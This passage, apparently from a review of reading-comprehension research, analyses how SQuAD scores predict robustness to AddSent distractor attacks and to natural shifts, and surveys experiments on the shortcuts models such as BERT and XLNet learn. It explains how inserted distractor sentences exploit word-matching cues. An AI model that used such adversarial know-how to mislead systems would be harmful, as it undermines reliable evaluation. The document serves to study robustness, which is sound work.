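Adding five systems raised R² from 0.17 to 0.71, mainly because the twenty systems differ more widely than the original fifteen. The standard deviation of their SQuAD scores rose from 3.2 points to 5.5, and an error of five points matters less when the scores are further apart. The predictions hardly improved when measured in points, with the typical error falling from about 5.0 to about 4.8.

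For a line with slope *b*, a spread of SQuAD scores *s<sub>x</sub>* and a typical error *s<sub>e</sub>*, R² is approximately

$$R^2 \approx \frac{b^2 s_x^2}{b^2 s_x^2 + s_e^2}$$

Statisticians call this effect restriction of range. If the slope stays at 1.35 and the error at 4.8, but the systems have only the 2017 spread of 3.2, the formula gives an R² of about 0.45, even though the relation between the two tests is the same.

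Much of the drop in R² from 0.45 to 0.17 comes from a single system, Dynamic Chunk Reader. It has the lowest SQuAD score of the fifteen but an average AddSent score, which flattens the fitted line. Without it, the slope for the 2017 networks rises from 0.66 to about 1.25, close to the figure for all twenty, and R² rises to about 0.33. Because the slope depends so heavily on one system, it is weak evidence that gains in 2017 failed to carry over to AddSent.

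### Rerunning the leaderboard

Miller and colleagues tested a much larger collection of systems, more than 100, from 2016 designs to XLNet. They could do this because the SQuAD leaderboard required every team to upload its program to CodaLab, a website that stores software so that others can run it. They ran each program with its original settings on new test questions, and they give AddSent and AddOneSent results for 93 of the programs.

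Seven of the 2017 systems got exactly the same scores on both attacks as in Jia and Liang's study. Their SQuAD scores differ slightly because Miller and colleagues used the official test results, while Jia and Liang used a sample of 1,000 development questions. The single-model Mnemonic Reader, for example, scored 80.1 in Miller and colleagues' study and 78.5 in Jia and Liang's.

The study mainly aimed to measure the effect of natural distribution shift. Earlier comparisons had mostly tested SQuAD systems on other teams' datasets, which differed from SQuAD in the source of the text, the instructions to question writers and the style of the answers all at once. Human scores differ by 10 points between SQuAD and NewsQA, so a system's drop on NewsQA could have many causes. Miller and colleagues changed only the source of the text, and even matched passage lengths and the original wage, adjusted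 for inflation.

| Test | Systems' mean drop | People's drop | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia articles | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |
| AddOneSent | 25.6 | 3.4 | 1.48 | 0.79 |
| AddSent | 35.4 | 13.1 | 1.51 | 0.73 |

The human figures for the first four tests come from the researchers themselves, and those for the two attacks come from Jia and Liang's crowdworkers, so the two sets are not strictly comparable. This doesn't affect the general pattern that people lose at most about three points on the new kinds of text, while systems lose many more on two of the three.

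### Whether years of competition had spoiled the test

A SQuAD score might also predict little because hundreds of attempts at one leaderboard could have produced systems that suit only that test set. This problem, called adaptive overfitting, can arise even though developers never see the test questions, because they see their scores and keep the changes that raise them.

Miller and colleagues separate it from other causes by splitting the difference between two test results. Let *L* be a system's loss, the amount by which it falls short of a perfect score. *S* is the old test set and *S*′ the new one, while *D* and *D*′ are the larger populations of questions from which the two sets come:

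$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

The term *L<sub>S</sub>* − *L<sub>D</sub>* measures the effect of adapting to the old test set. The middle term reflects a real change in the kind of question. The last term is the sampling error in the new test set, and this error is small when the set has about 8,000 questions or more.

The scores on new Wikipedia articles showed no serious sign of overfitting. The middle term should be close to zero for these articles, so a large drop would point to overfitting. Overfitting should also cause the largest drops in the latest systems, whose developers had the most feedback, and make the points bend away from a straight line as SQuAD scores rise. The points instead fit a line with an R² of 0.99.

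The slope of 0.92 means that higher-scoring systems tended to lose slightly more on the new articles, as they would if they had overfit the original test. Most systems with SQuAD scores below 77 lost less than a point, while XLNet lost 2.7. But the researchers, who had never competed on the leaderboard, also lost 2.7 points, so slightly harder or messier questions are a simpler explanation.

Systems' scores on the development set, whose answers are public, also matched their test scores, except for XLNet-123++ and two versions of Common-sense Governed BERT-123, all of which had used the development set as training data. AddSent's questions come from the development set, so these three systems had already seen the passages and the right answers. XLNet-123++ and XLNet-123 both score 94.9 on SQuAD, but under AddSent XLNet-123++ gets 77.2 and XLNet-123 gets 68.9. XLNet-123++ may well score higher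 because it memorized answers during training.

### Whether the new questions were simply harder

Reddit posts and product reviews might call for more difficult reading than an encyclopedia. To test this, Miller and colleagues sorted questions by some measure of difficulty, found each system's F1 on each sort, and worked out what it would score if only the mixture changed. If *F<sub>t</sub>* is a system's F1 on SQuAD questions of type *t*, and *w*′<sub>*t*</sub> is the share of that type in the new test, the prediction is

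$$\hat F = \sum_t w'_t F_t$$

In one example, a system scores 100 on one type of answer and 75 on another. If the test has equal numbers of each, the system scores 87.5. If the harder type grows to 70% of the test, its predicted score is 82.5.

Sorting questions by answer type predicts a drop of two or three points on Reddit, where the actual average drop was 14.0 points. Sorting them by how much the structure of the question differs from that of the answer sentence predicts a drop of 1.9 points. The researchers also read 192 questions from each test and labeled the reasoning each required. About 20% of the Reddit sample required outside knowledge to connect the question's words with the passage's, compared with 8% of the SQuAD sample, but the drop predicted from the reasoning labels was barely distinguishable from zero.

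Faulty questions don't explain the drops either. When the researchers removed malformed questions and wrong answers from the Amazon set by hand, the systems' average score changed by less than a tenth of a point. Systems did lose proportionally less on questions where all the crowdworkers had given the same answer. Such questions tend to be clearer, so difficulty in the form of ambiguity may account for some of the drop, though it had little effect on the human readers.

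All of these calculations assume that a system does equally well on a given type of question wherever the text comes from. Their failure suggests that this assumption is wrong. Miller and colleagues do not establish what in a Reddit post or a product review causes the systems to make more mistakes.

### Distractors compared with new kinds of text

SQuAD scores predict accuracy under the two attacks less well than accuracy on any of the natural shifts. R² falls from 0.89 on Amazon reviews to 0.79 under AddOneSent and 0.73 under AddSent. Scores under the attacks are noisier because they are based on only 1,000 questions, compared with about 10,000 in the natural tests, but this noise is much too small to matter. A score based on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points, while the typical distance from the AddSent line is about 6 points. AddSent's search for the worst sentence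 can't be the whole reason for the weaker fit either, since AddOneSent doesn't search.

A more likely explanation is that the attacks test a narrower skill. An Amazon review changes the vocabulary, style and subject, and a system that reads better should handle most of those changes better. A distractor mainly tests whether a system checks names and dates before accepting a sentence that looks right. Two systems can differ a good deal in this and still get the same SQuAD score. The single versions of Conductor-net and Interactive AoA Reader, both from the 2017 generation, each score 81.9 on SQuAD, but under AddSent Conductor-net scores 53.5 and Interactive AoA Reader 39.1.

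XLNet's results show that success on one kind of test doesn't guarantee success on another. It ranks first on SQuAD and, excluding XLNet-123++, has the highest scores under both attacks, 76.5 and 83.5. On New York Times articles, however, it scores only 84.4, which is 10.7 points below its SQuAD score and behind 33 other systems. The related XLNet-123 scores 92.8 on the same articles.

XLNet's exact-match score on the same articles fell by about 40 points, far more than its F1, so the model was probably finding the right place in most passages but misjudging where the answer started or ended. Miller and colleagues suspected unusual characters in the text, such as curly quotation marks, but replacing them didn't remove the drop. Under AddSent, XLNet's exact-match score fell by 18.7 points, almost the same drop as in its F1.

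XLNet also comes closer to human accuracy, trailing people by 5.7 points under AddOneSent, where BERT trailed by 18.5. Under AddSent it trails by only 3.0, though AddSent's repeated tries make people look worse than they are. XLNet still loses more than three times as many points to a single random distractor as people do, 11.6 against 3.4. The final scores understate this difference because XLNet starts from a higher ordinary score than people do.

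### How a steep slope can leave a large gap

A slope of 1.51 may sound like good news that contradicts an average drop of 35.4 points. There is no contradiction, because the slope describes differences between systems and the gap describes the level of their scores. If *x* is the SQuAD score and the AddSent score is *a* + *bx*, then

$$\text{gap} = x - (a + bx) = -a - (b-1)x$$

With *b* = 1.51, each extra point on SQuAD narrows the gap between SQuAD and AddSent scores by about half a point. The 93 systems average 84.5 on SQuAD, so gaining the remaining 15.5 points would narrow the gap by only about 8. If the linear trend held, a system that scored 100 on SQuAD would score about 72 under AddSent. The gap would still be 28 points, and the AddSent score would be lower than people's.

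The leaderboard results as a whole suggest a slope above 1, which means the gap would close slowly as systems improve on SQuAD. With a slope of exactly 1, every system would lose the same amount. Below 1, the better systems would lose more and the gap would widen with further progress, which is roughly what the average over the 2017 systems suggested.

### Stretching the ends of the scale

The figure of 72 is not very reliable, because the five systems with SQuAD scores over 94 all lie above the line, most of them by more than 6 points. A straight line also has a built-in problem near the ends of a percentage scale, because it counts every five-point gain the same. Going from 50 to 55 removes a tenth of the remaining errors, while going from 90 to 95 removes half of them.

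Probit scaling deals with this by stretching the two ends. It replaces a score *x*, written as a fraction between 0 and 1, by

$$\operatorname{probit}(x) = \Phi^{-1}(x)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal (bell-shaped) curve. In other words, it finds the point on the curve with a share *x* of the area to its left. A score of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The step from 50% to 60% is 0.25 on this scale, and the step from 90% to 95%, half as many points, is 0.36.

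After this change, Miller and colleagues' R² for AddSent rises from 0.73 to 0.82, and the slope becomes 0.99. A slope so close to 1 means that the attack moves every system down the stretched scale by nearly the same distance, a little over one unit. On the ordinary scale this corresponds to roughly

| SQuAD F1 | Expected AddSent F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 41 | 39 |
| 90 | 58 | 32 |
| 95 | 71 | 24 |

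The last five points on SQuAD now go with about 13 points under AddSent, which is closer to how the best systems behave. The attacks' steeper slopes compared with the natural shifts are also less remarkable on the probit scale, where the four natural tests have slopes between 0.83 and 0.95, not far below AddSent's 0.99. Much of the steepness on the ordinary scale arises because AddSent moves scores toward the middle of the range, where systems have more room to differ.

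Stretching also improves the fit for image classifiers. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that it helps most when scores span a wide range, as on two image tests where R² rose from 0.98 to almost exactly 1. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) instead uses the logit, log(*x*/(1 − *x*)), which stretches the ends similarly and fits its data marginally better.

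Nobody has a settled explanation for why the probit scale works. The line can be exact in a theoretical model of data and classifiers, but *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) shows that trends that look straight on the probit scale arise under more general conditions. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, two joined straight segments on the ordinary scale fit the scores almost exactly as well. The probit line is safest as a description of systems already tested. If extended upward, it reaches 100 on both tests at once, so it predicts that the gap will vanish, whereas the straight line predicts that 28 points will remain. The data from the 93 systems are not enough to determine which prediction is right.

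On some datasets, neither scale gives a straight line. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) finds that the relation also stays curved after probit scaling when the data contain spurious correlations, which are cues that occur with the right answer but aren't the reason it is right. Word overlap in SQuAD could be such a cue, which may be one reason AddSent still fits less well than the natural shifts. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) likewise treats the linear trend as a rule of thumb that is useful for choosing models but fails on some benchmarks.

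### Effective robustness

Once there is a trend, it can serve as a baseline for judging individual systems. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a system's distance above the baseline its effective robustness. Write acc₁ for its ordinary accuracy, acc₂ for its accuracy on the changed test, and β for the function that gives the expected acc₂ at each level of acc₁. Then

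$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

They explain the need for it with two imaginary classifiers. One scores 80% on the original test and 75% on the changed test, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second still scores higher on the changed test, but its lead shrinks from 10 points to 1, so they would call the first more robust.

The residuals of the twenty systems roughly estimated this quantity. For the leaderboard, one can draw a line with Miller and colleagues' slope of 1.51 through the average of the 93 systems.

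| System | SQuAD F1 | AddSent F1 | Expected | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 95.1 | 76.5 | 65 | +11 |
| BERT-Large baseline | 92.7 | 61.3 | 61 | 0 |
| Conductor-net, single | 81.9 | 53.5 | 45 | +8 |
| Interactive AoA Reader, single | 81.9 | 39.1 | 45 | −6 |
| BiDAF + Self-Attention | 81.0 | 36.4 | 44 | −7 |
| Mnemonic Reader, single | 80.1 | 46.6 | 42 | +4 |
| Match-LSTM, ensemble | 77.0 | 29.4 | 38 | −8 |

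Mnemonic Reader is above the line and Match-LSTM below it, as they were among the twenty. BERT drops from 4 points above the line to level with it. Its AddSent score is nearly the same in both studies, but many other BERT systems help determine the leaderboard line. Effective robustness always depends on which systems are used to fit the line. It also depends on the scale, since XLNet's falls from 11 points to about 5 if the baseline is the probit line.

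The larger collection also helps check Jia and Liang's guess that Mnemonic Reader's resistance came from a layer relating distant parts of the passage. All four tested versions of its successor, Reinforced Mnemonic Reader, are 5 to 10 points above the line. But BiDAF + Self-Attention, which has a layer that does much the same thing, is 7 points below, and three other systems with "self-attention" in their names are also below the line. Such a layer can't be enough by itself, and Mnemonic Reader's advantage may have come from some other part of its design.

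A high ρ doesn't make a system useful. A change that lowered a system's ordinary score a great deal and its score under attack only a little would raise ρ, even though the system would be worse on both tests. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which is the gain in acc₂ over the same system without the change. They found cases where one measure was positive and the other negative. When they tested image classifiers on neighboring frames of a video, those trained to resist adversarial noise were 6.7 points above the trend on average, but 8.5 points less accurate on the changed test than comparable classifiers without that training.

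Their results are another reason not to treat resistance to distractors as general robustness. Among image classifiers trained on extra data or with a method meant to make them robust, effective robustness to artificial damage such as blur had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to a newly collected set of ordinary photographs, and resistance to adversarial noise had a correlation of about zero. XLNet seems to show the same pattern in reading comprehension, since it is 11 points above the trend on AddSent but about 7 below it on the New York Times test set.

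### How much a lead on SQuAD is worth

Across the full leaderboard, SQuAD scores predict how systems rank on AddSent fairly well. The R² of 0.73 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85, and most of the top systems on one test are also near the top on the other. However, SQuAD scores overestimate AddSent scores by 35 points on average.

The claim often holds among systems of similar strength. For the 34 systems that score between 80 and 86 on SQuAD, AddSent scores range from 36.3 to 53.9, and SQuAD scores barely predict them (R² is about 0.03). Most of the drop in R² is expected, because restricting the range this much would lower it to about 0.15 even if the overall trend held unchanged within the group.

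The top 23 systems also span a narrow range on SQuAD, only 4.5 points (90.6 to 95.1), yet R² among them is about 0.61, with a slope of 3.2. Leaving out the three that had trained on the development set raises R² to about 0.75. Nearly all of these systems are versions of BERT or XLNet, so they differ less in basic design than the 2017 systems did. Whatever made some of them better at SQuAD, such as more or better training on general text, may also have made them better at rejecting distractors. In the middle group, teams were gaining a point or two with varied designs, and many of those gains were unrelated to distractors.

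The overall trend can be turned into rough odds. Take two leaderboard systems, one of them *d* points ahead on SQuAD. If their distances from the line are independent and follow a bell curve with a typical size of 6.4 points, the chance that the leader is also ahead under AddSent is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.51\,d}{6.4\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

This is about 57% for a lead of one point, which is little better than chance. It rises to 80% for a lead of five points and 95% for ten. Most new leaderboard entries beat the previous one by a point or less.

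## Experiments on the shortcuts that SQuAD rewards

A SQuAD score does not show whether a system connects the meaning of the question with the meaning of the passage or uses a shortcut, a cue that is enough to find most answers in a dataset without making that connection. For example, when a question asks for a city, the system might pick the only city in the passage. A system that relies on such cues should keep much of its score when little besides the cue is left, and fail when the cue points to the wrong answer. Several groups tested this between 2017 and 2022 by removing parts of the question or passage, or by changing which cues worked in the training data.

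### Answer type and nearby keywords

In *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017) proposed a simple rule: look for a span of the type the question asks for, such as a date for "when", near words from the question. One SQuAD question asks when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage first says that building took place in many palaces and churches, then lists examples with dates. A full understanding requires both sentences, but the date next to the church's name, 1688–1692, is enough to apply the rule.

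They first built a program that does little more than apply the rule. It compares the expected answer type with every span of up to ten words and measures how many question words appear within 5, 10 and 20 words on either side of the span. It scored 56.2 on the development set, about five points above the original logistic regression baseline. They then built a recurrent network, which reads the passage word by word, and added features to it one at a time.

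| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| Type-and-keyword program | 56.2 |
| Recurrent network | 58.2 |
| The same, with a mark on passage words that occur in the question | 71.8 |
| The same, with a second, weighted mark | 74.9 |
| The same, with information about spelling (FastQA) | 76.3 |

The yes-or-no mark alone added 13.6 points. The finished system, FastQA, scored 77.1 on the official test set, and BiDAF, which has a much more elaborate mechanism for comparing the question with the passage, scored 77.3.

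A shortcut accounts for only part of the 13.6 points. Without the mark, the network processes the passage before it has any information about the question, so it has to keep track of anything a question might ask about. Knowing where the question's words occur would also help a careful reader.

Weissenborn and colleagues also examined FastQA's answers by hand. The rule accounted for 44 of 50 correct answers and 35 of 55 mistakes. The mistakes are better evidence that FastQA follows the rule, because a correct answer with question words nearby fits the rule however FastQA found it. FastQA wrongly answered a question about the date of Fresno's record low temperature. The passage gives the date of the record high just before that of the record low, so ordinary SQuAD passages sometimes contain distractors.

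### Leaving out the question or the passage

A cruder shortcut would be to answer without using the question, or without using the passage. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested this with QANet, then one of the best SQuAD systems. They made the questions useless by assigning them to passages at random, and the passages useless by replacing the text with random words and scattering the answers to the relevant questions among them.

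QANet scored 79.1 on the normal SQuAD data, 14.8 with only the passage and 4.0 with only the question. Other datasets did much worse on this check. On the Children's Book Test, where the task is to fill in a missing word, another network predicted missing verbs more accurately without the passage (55.7%) than with it (52.5%). Kaushik and Lipton concluded that SQuAD was unusually well designed.

The passage-only score is low partly because a system that sees only the passage has to give the same answer to every question about it. SQuAD has about 4.6 questions per passage, so if their answers differ, such a system can get at most about 22% exactly right. QANet got 10.9%, about half of that maximum. The experiment rules out shortcuts that ignore the question entirely, but a system could still ignore most of it.

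*What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara et al., 2018) gave BiDAF only the beginning of each question. SQuAD questions average about 12 words.

| Part of the question | F1 on SQuAD |
|---|---|
| All of it | 77.2 |
| First four words | 44.6 |
| First two words | 25.0 |
| First word | 14.9 |

The first four words of a question often give the answer type and part of the subject, as in "What city did Tesla", and BiDAF keeps more than half of its score when it sees only these words. The remaining words add 33 points, so BiDAF does use them. Sugawara and colleagues read 60 SQuAD questions and found only ten with a single plausible candidate answer, so a system usually needs more than the answer type to choose among the candidates.

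Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, ran similar tests with BERT on SQuAD 2.0, a later version that includes questions the passage doesn't answer. BERT scored 75.6 with full questions, 36.4 with the first half of each question, 22.8 with only the first word and 49.5 with no question at all. About half of the test questions have no answer, so a system that always declined to answer would score about 50, and the 49.5 is therefore not evidence that BERT can find answers without a question.

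Shuffling the passage's sentences lowered BERT's score by only 5.1 points. This is weak evidence of a shortcut, because most SQuAD questions don't depend on sentence order. Sugawara and colleagues cite a finding by Min and colleagues that one sentence is enough to answer 92% of SQuAD questions.

Sen and Saffari also replaced some of the training answers with random text from the same passage. BERT's score on answerable questions fell from 78.5 to 73.9 when half the answers were random, and to 32.1 when 90% were. They inferred that some test questions must be trivially easy. But BERT may have learned from the remaining correct answers, since they follow a consistent rule that the random ones lack. Even with 90% replaced, more than 8,000 correct answers remained.

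### Questions cut to two words

The first words of a question may not be the ones a system relies on. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, therefore let the system's own behavior determine which words to keep. If *f*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that a system gives to answer *y* for question *x*, and *x*<sub>−*i*</sub> is the question without its *i*th word, the importance of that word is

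$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

Their procedure removes the least important words one by one as long as the system's answer doesn't change. They estimated importance from gradients, which is faster than rerunning the system without each word, and tried several orders of removal to find the shortest question.

The shortened questions for DrQA, a SQuAD system from 2017, averaged 2.3 words. When "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to "did", DrQA still gave the correct answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On 200 questions that DrQA had answered correctly, crowdworkers scored 80.6 with the full question but only 31.7 with the shortened one.

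Another example resembles AddSent more closely. The passage says that the Panthers used the practice facility at San Jose State and that the Broncos practiced at Stanford University. The question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The procedure removed "Broncos" first. Without that word, a person can't tell which team the question is about, but DrQA still answered Stanford with about the same confidence.

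The procedure searches for a short question that happens to preserve the answer, so these results don't mean that DrQA uses only two words when it has the full question. BiDAF scored only 25.0 when given the first two words of every question. Feng and colleagues mainly blame overconfidence, since ordinary training never trains a system to give low confidence when a question makes no sense. They gave DrQA further training that rewarded uncertainty on the shortened questions. The procedure could then shorten questions only to an average of 5.0 words. DrQA's ordinary accuracy rose slightly, from 77.4 to 78.0, so the overconfidence wasn't necessary for a good SQuAD score.

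### Which distractors succeed

If a system matches only some of a question's words, a distractor should be more effective when it keeps those words. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, tested this directly on QANet. They measured each word's influence by integrated gradients. Let *F* be the probability of the system's answer, *x* the question in numerical form and *x*′ an empty question. The influence of the *i*th input is

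$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The formula computes each input's influence by summing how much that input changes the probability as the question goes gradually from empty to full. The influences add up to the total change in probability.

Of 1,000 AddSent distractors for questions that QANet had originally answered correctly, 508 made it answer incorrectly. Distractors that left out a high-influence noun or adjective from the question succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 60% for the others.

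For the question "Who was Count of Melfi", the distractor "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" did not fool the system. Changing "Bracco" back to "Melfi" made the distractor work, even though it still described a mayor rather than a count. A distractor could also fool the system when the changed word had little influence. In a question about Super Bowl XXIV, QANet gave little weight to "Super", and a distractor about "Champ Bowl XXV" fooled it.

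This result supports the shortcut explanation better than the tests with missing words do, because it helps predict which distractors will work. The prediction is still rough, since many distractors that kept all the influential words failed and more than a third of those that dropped one succeeded.

Sugawara and colleagues identified the passage sentence that shares the most words with each SQuAD question, ignoring very common words. This sentence contains the answer for 76.3% of the questions, although the average passage has about five sentences. BiDAF scored 80.6 on those questions and 66.4 on the rest.

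In the AddSent file, the most similar sentence contains the answer for 65.7% of the items, and BiDAF scored 58.2 on those. (These scores average over every item, so they are higher than official AddSent scores, which count only the worst distractor for each question.) When the researchers deleted all the other sentences, including any distractor, BiDAF's score rose to 81.1. It could usually find the answer within the right sentence but often failed to choose that sentence.

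The same figures show that BiDAF does not simply count shared words, since a program that did would have chosen the right sentence for all of those items. BiDAF may respond to longer matching phrases or to words in the same order, both of which AddSent preserves when it turns a question into a statement.

### When answers are always in the first sentence

The usual position of answers in a passage can also be a cue. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, made this cue reliable by training BERT only on the SQuAD questions whose answers are in the first sentence of the passage, about a third of the training set (28,263 of 87,599). They then tested it on the full development set.

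| Training questions | F1, answer in first sentence | F1, answer elsewhere | F1, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those with the answer in the first sentence | 85.8 | 12.1 | 37.5 |
| Full training set | 88.7 | 88.6 | 88.6 |

BERT scored 85.1 when trained on the same number of randomly chosen questions, so the smaller amount of data doesn't explain the collapse. The position cue was always right in the restricted training data, and BERT learned it. With the full training set, BERT did equally well wherever the answer was.

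Position can't explain why AddSent works. A system biased toward the first sentence would be less likely to choose a distractor at the end of the passage, and a BERT model trained on all of SQuAD has no such bias.

Ko and colleagues then found a way to prevent BERT from learning the position cue. During training, they combined the network's probability *p<sub>i</sub>* that the answer starts or ends at word *i* with a guess *b<sub>i</sub>* based only on position:

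$$\hat p_i = \operatorname{softmax}\big(\log p_i + g(X)\log b_i\big)$$

Here *g*(*X*) is a learned weight that depends on the example. Because *b<sub>i</sub>* already supplies what position can predict, the network gains little by relearning it and must learn something else to improve. When the researchers dropped *b<sub>i</sub>* at test time, BERT scored 79.8 on answers elsewhere in the passage, up from 12.1, with the same first-sentence training questions. The training data contained enough information for a more general way of answering, but BERT had not learned it through ordinary training. The method works only if the designers already know which cue to remove.

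### What systems learn first

In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built pairs of examples from SQuAD to study how shortcuts compete with a more demanding skill. One question is "When did Luther graduate?" In the challenging version, the passage says that he entered the University of Erfurt in 1501 and received his master's degree in 1506. In the shortcut version, only the sentence with 1506 remains, so a system can answer by finding a date. To reduce the number of words that questions shared with passages, they reworded the questions by translating them into German, then Chinese, then back into English.

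BiDAF was trained on sets in which 0% to 90% of the questions were shortcut versions and the rest were challenging versions. As the shortcut share rose from 0% to 90%, its score on challenging test questions fell from 69 to 55, while its score on shortcut questions stayed roughly steady. BERT showed a similar decline, as did both models on a second set of question pairs designed around word matching.

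Shortcut questions were also easier to learn. BERT reached a score of 90 on the shortcut training questions after 250 steps, but needed 350 steps on the challenging ones. When Lai and colleagues blocked part of BERT's final layer, the model needed 96 of the layer's units to reach 91 on shortcut questions and 384 to reach the same score on challenging ones.

When a training set mixed shortcut and challenging versions of questions, the systems at first improved much faster on the shortcut versions. With 10% shortcut questions, BiDAF's gap between the two versions later narrowed slightly, from 27 points to 24. With 90%, its score on challenging questions stayed nearly level for the next 800 steps. Lai and colleagues suggest that once the shortcut works for most questions, the network makes too few mistakes to push it toward a harder method.

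Part of BiDAF's 14-point decline may be due to having fewer challenging questions to train on. Each added shortcut version replaced a challenging one, so a training set with 90% shortcuts had only about 630 challenging questions, compared with 6,306 in a set with none. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the harm done by the shortcuts themselves. The challenging questions are also harder, which probably explains some of the remaining gap.

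When several shortcuts work equally well, systems learn some more readily than others. For *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) selected training questions that could be answered using any of three cues: the answer was in the passage's first sentence, it was in the sentence with the longest phrase in common with the question, and it was the passage's only name or number of the right type. They then tested BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on questions for which only one of the cues worked. Throughout training and on two datasets, both models did best when that cue was the answer's position.

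To measure how easy each cue is to learn, the researchers calculated a description length. They trained a model on a small part of the data, used it to predict the next part, added that part to the training data and repeated the process. If *D<sub>k</sub>* is the *k*th part of the data and *p*<sub>*k*−1</sub> is the probability given by the model trained on all the parts before it, the total is

$$L = \sum_{k}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in D_k} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{k-1}(y \mid x)}$$

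A smaller total means that the model learned to predict the answers sooner. On SQuAD questions where only one cue worked, the totals in thousands of bits were

| Working cue | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 4.65 | 4.22 |
| Longest shared phrase | 4.94 | 3.73 |
| Only candidate of the right type | 5.75 | 4.52 |

BERT preferred position over the other two cues, which matches the order of their description lengths. RoBERTa also preferred position, even though the shared phrase had a shorter description length, so description length does not fully explain these preferences.

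Shinoda and colleagues found that models needed a smaller share of counterexamples to do equally well with and without a cue if the cue was easy to learn. In SQuAD, about two thirds of the answers are outside the first sentence, which probably explains why BERT did not learn a position cue from the full training set. Counterexamples to word matching are less common, since the sentence most similar to the question contains the answer for about three quarters of the questions. Changing the share of counterexamples was not enough by itself to prevent models from relying on cues that are harder to learn.

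### A toy model

A simple calculation shows how a cue can produce a high SQuAD score together with a low adversarial one. Suppose a system truly reads a share *r* of the questions and always gets those right. On the rest it uses a cue that is right with probability *c*. If a distractor always defeats the cue and never affects true reading, the two scores are

$$\text{ordinary} = r + (1-r)c, \qquad \text{adversarial} = r$$

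Two quite different systems can then have the same ordinary score.

| System | *r* | *c* | Ordinary | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly uses the cue | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| Reads half the questions | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Training can raise *c* without changing *r*. A system with *r* = 0.20 and *c* = 0.60 has an ordinary score of 0.68. Raising *c* to 0.85 increases the ordinary score to 0.88 but leaves the adversarial score at 0.20. Raising *r* to 0.70 instead, with *c* still at 0.60, also gives an ordinary score of 0.88, but the adversarial score rises to 0.70. Ordinary training does not favor either result over the other.

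The formula also suggests why training might favor the cue. A small improvement in *c* raises the ordinary score by (1 − *r*) times that amount, while the same improvement in *r* raises it by (1 − *c*) times that amount. When *r* = 0.20 and *c* = 0.60, improving the cue raises the score twice as much as improving reading. The gain from reading shrinks as the cue improves, and when *c* reaches 0.85, improving the cue raises the score more than five times as much. If cues are also quicker to learn, as Lai and colleagues found, that is another reason they might develop first.

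The 2017 systems averaged about 75 on SQuAD and roughly 26 on the AddSent questions that had a distractor. In the toy model, that means *r* = 0.26 and *c* = 0.67. The later BERT ensemble, which scored 91.5 and about 53, would have *r* = 0.53 and *c* = 0.82. Under this model, the progress came from both better reading and better cues.

These estimates depend on several simplifications. Real systems don't switch cleanly between reading and a cue, reading can go wrong, and systems combine several cues. The most important simplification is that a distractor always defeats the cue. If it does so only with probability *d*, the adversarial score becomes

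$$r + (1-r)c(1-d)$$

If *d* were about 0.56, the first system in the table, with *r* = 0.20, would score 0.50 under attack. Its scores on both tests would then match the second system's, although it reads far fewer questions. Mudrakarta and colleagues' distractors succeeded only about half the time even on questions QANet had answered correctly, so two scores are not enough to measure how much a system reads.

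### How well the explanation holds up

The evidence for shortcuts is strongest where researchers changed the cue and the answers changed in the expected way. Systems failed more often when a distractor kept the words that influenced their answers. BERT learned to predict answers in the first sentence when all its training answers were there, and BiDAF got worse at distinguishing between two candidate answers as more of its training questions had only one candidate.

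The tests with missing words support a weaker conclusion. A system that keeps half its score after losing most of the question can use what remains, but it may not use the same method on the full question. Kaushik and Lipton's results also rule out the simplest version of the shortcut explanation, because the useful cues in SQuAD involve a match between the question and the passage, and a system must process both to some extent to find them.

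The toy model's sharp division between reading and cues also doesn't fit the data well. If reading depended only on how much the system could gain from it, BiDAF should have nearly stopped learning from challenging questions when they were a tenth of its training set, but it still scored 55 on them. Shinoda and colleagues also found that RoBERTa could answer some questions on which all three of their cues failed. Shortcuts also do little to explain why a string of unrelated common words can change a system's answer. Overconfidence on unfamiliar input, which Feng and colleagues blame for the two-word questions, seems to explain this better.

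The newest model in these experiments is RoBERTa, from 2019. The experiments explain the behavior of systems trained to select spans from SQuAD passages, but much larger models that learn from many kinds of text may use different cues.

### Whether failure shows a lack of understanding

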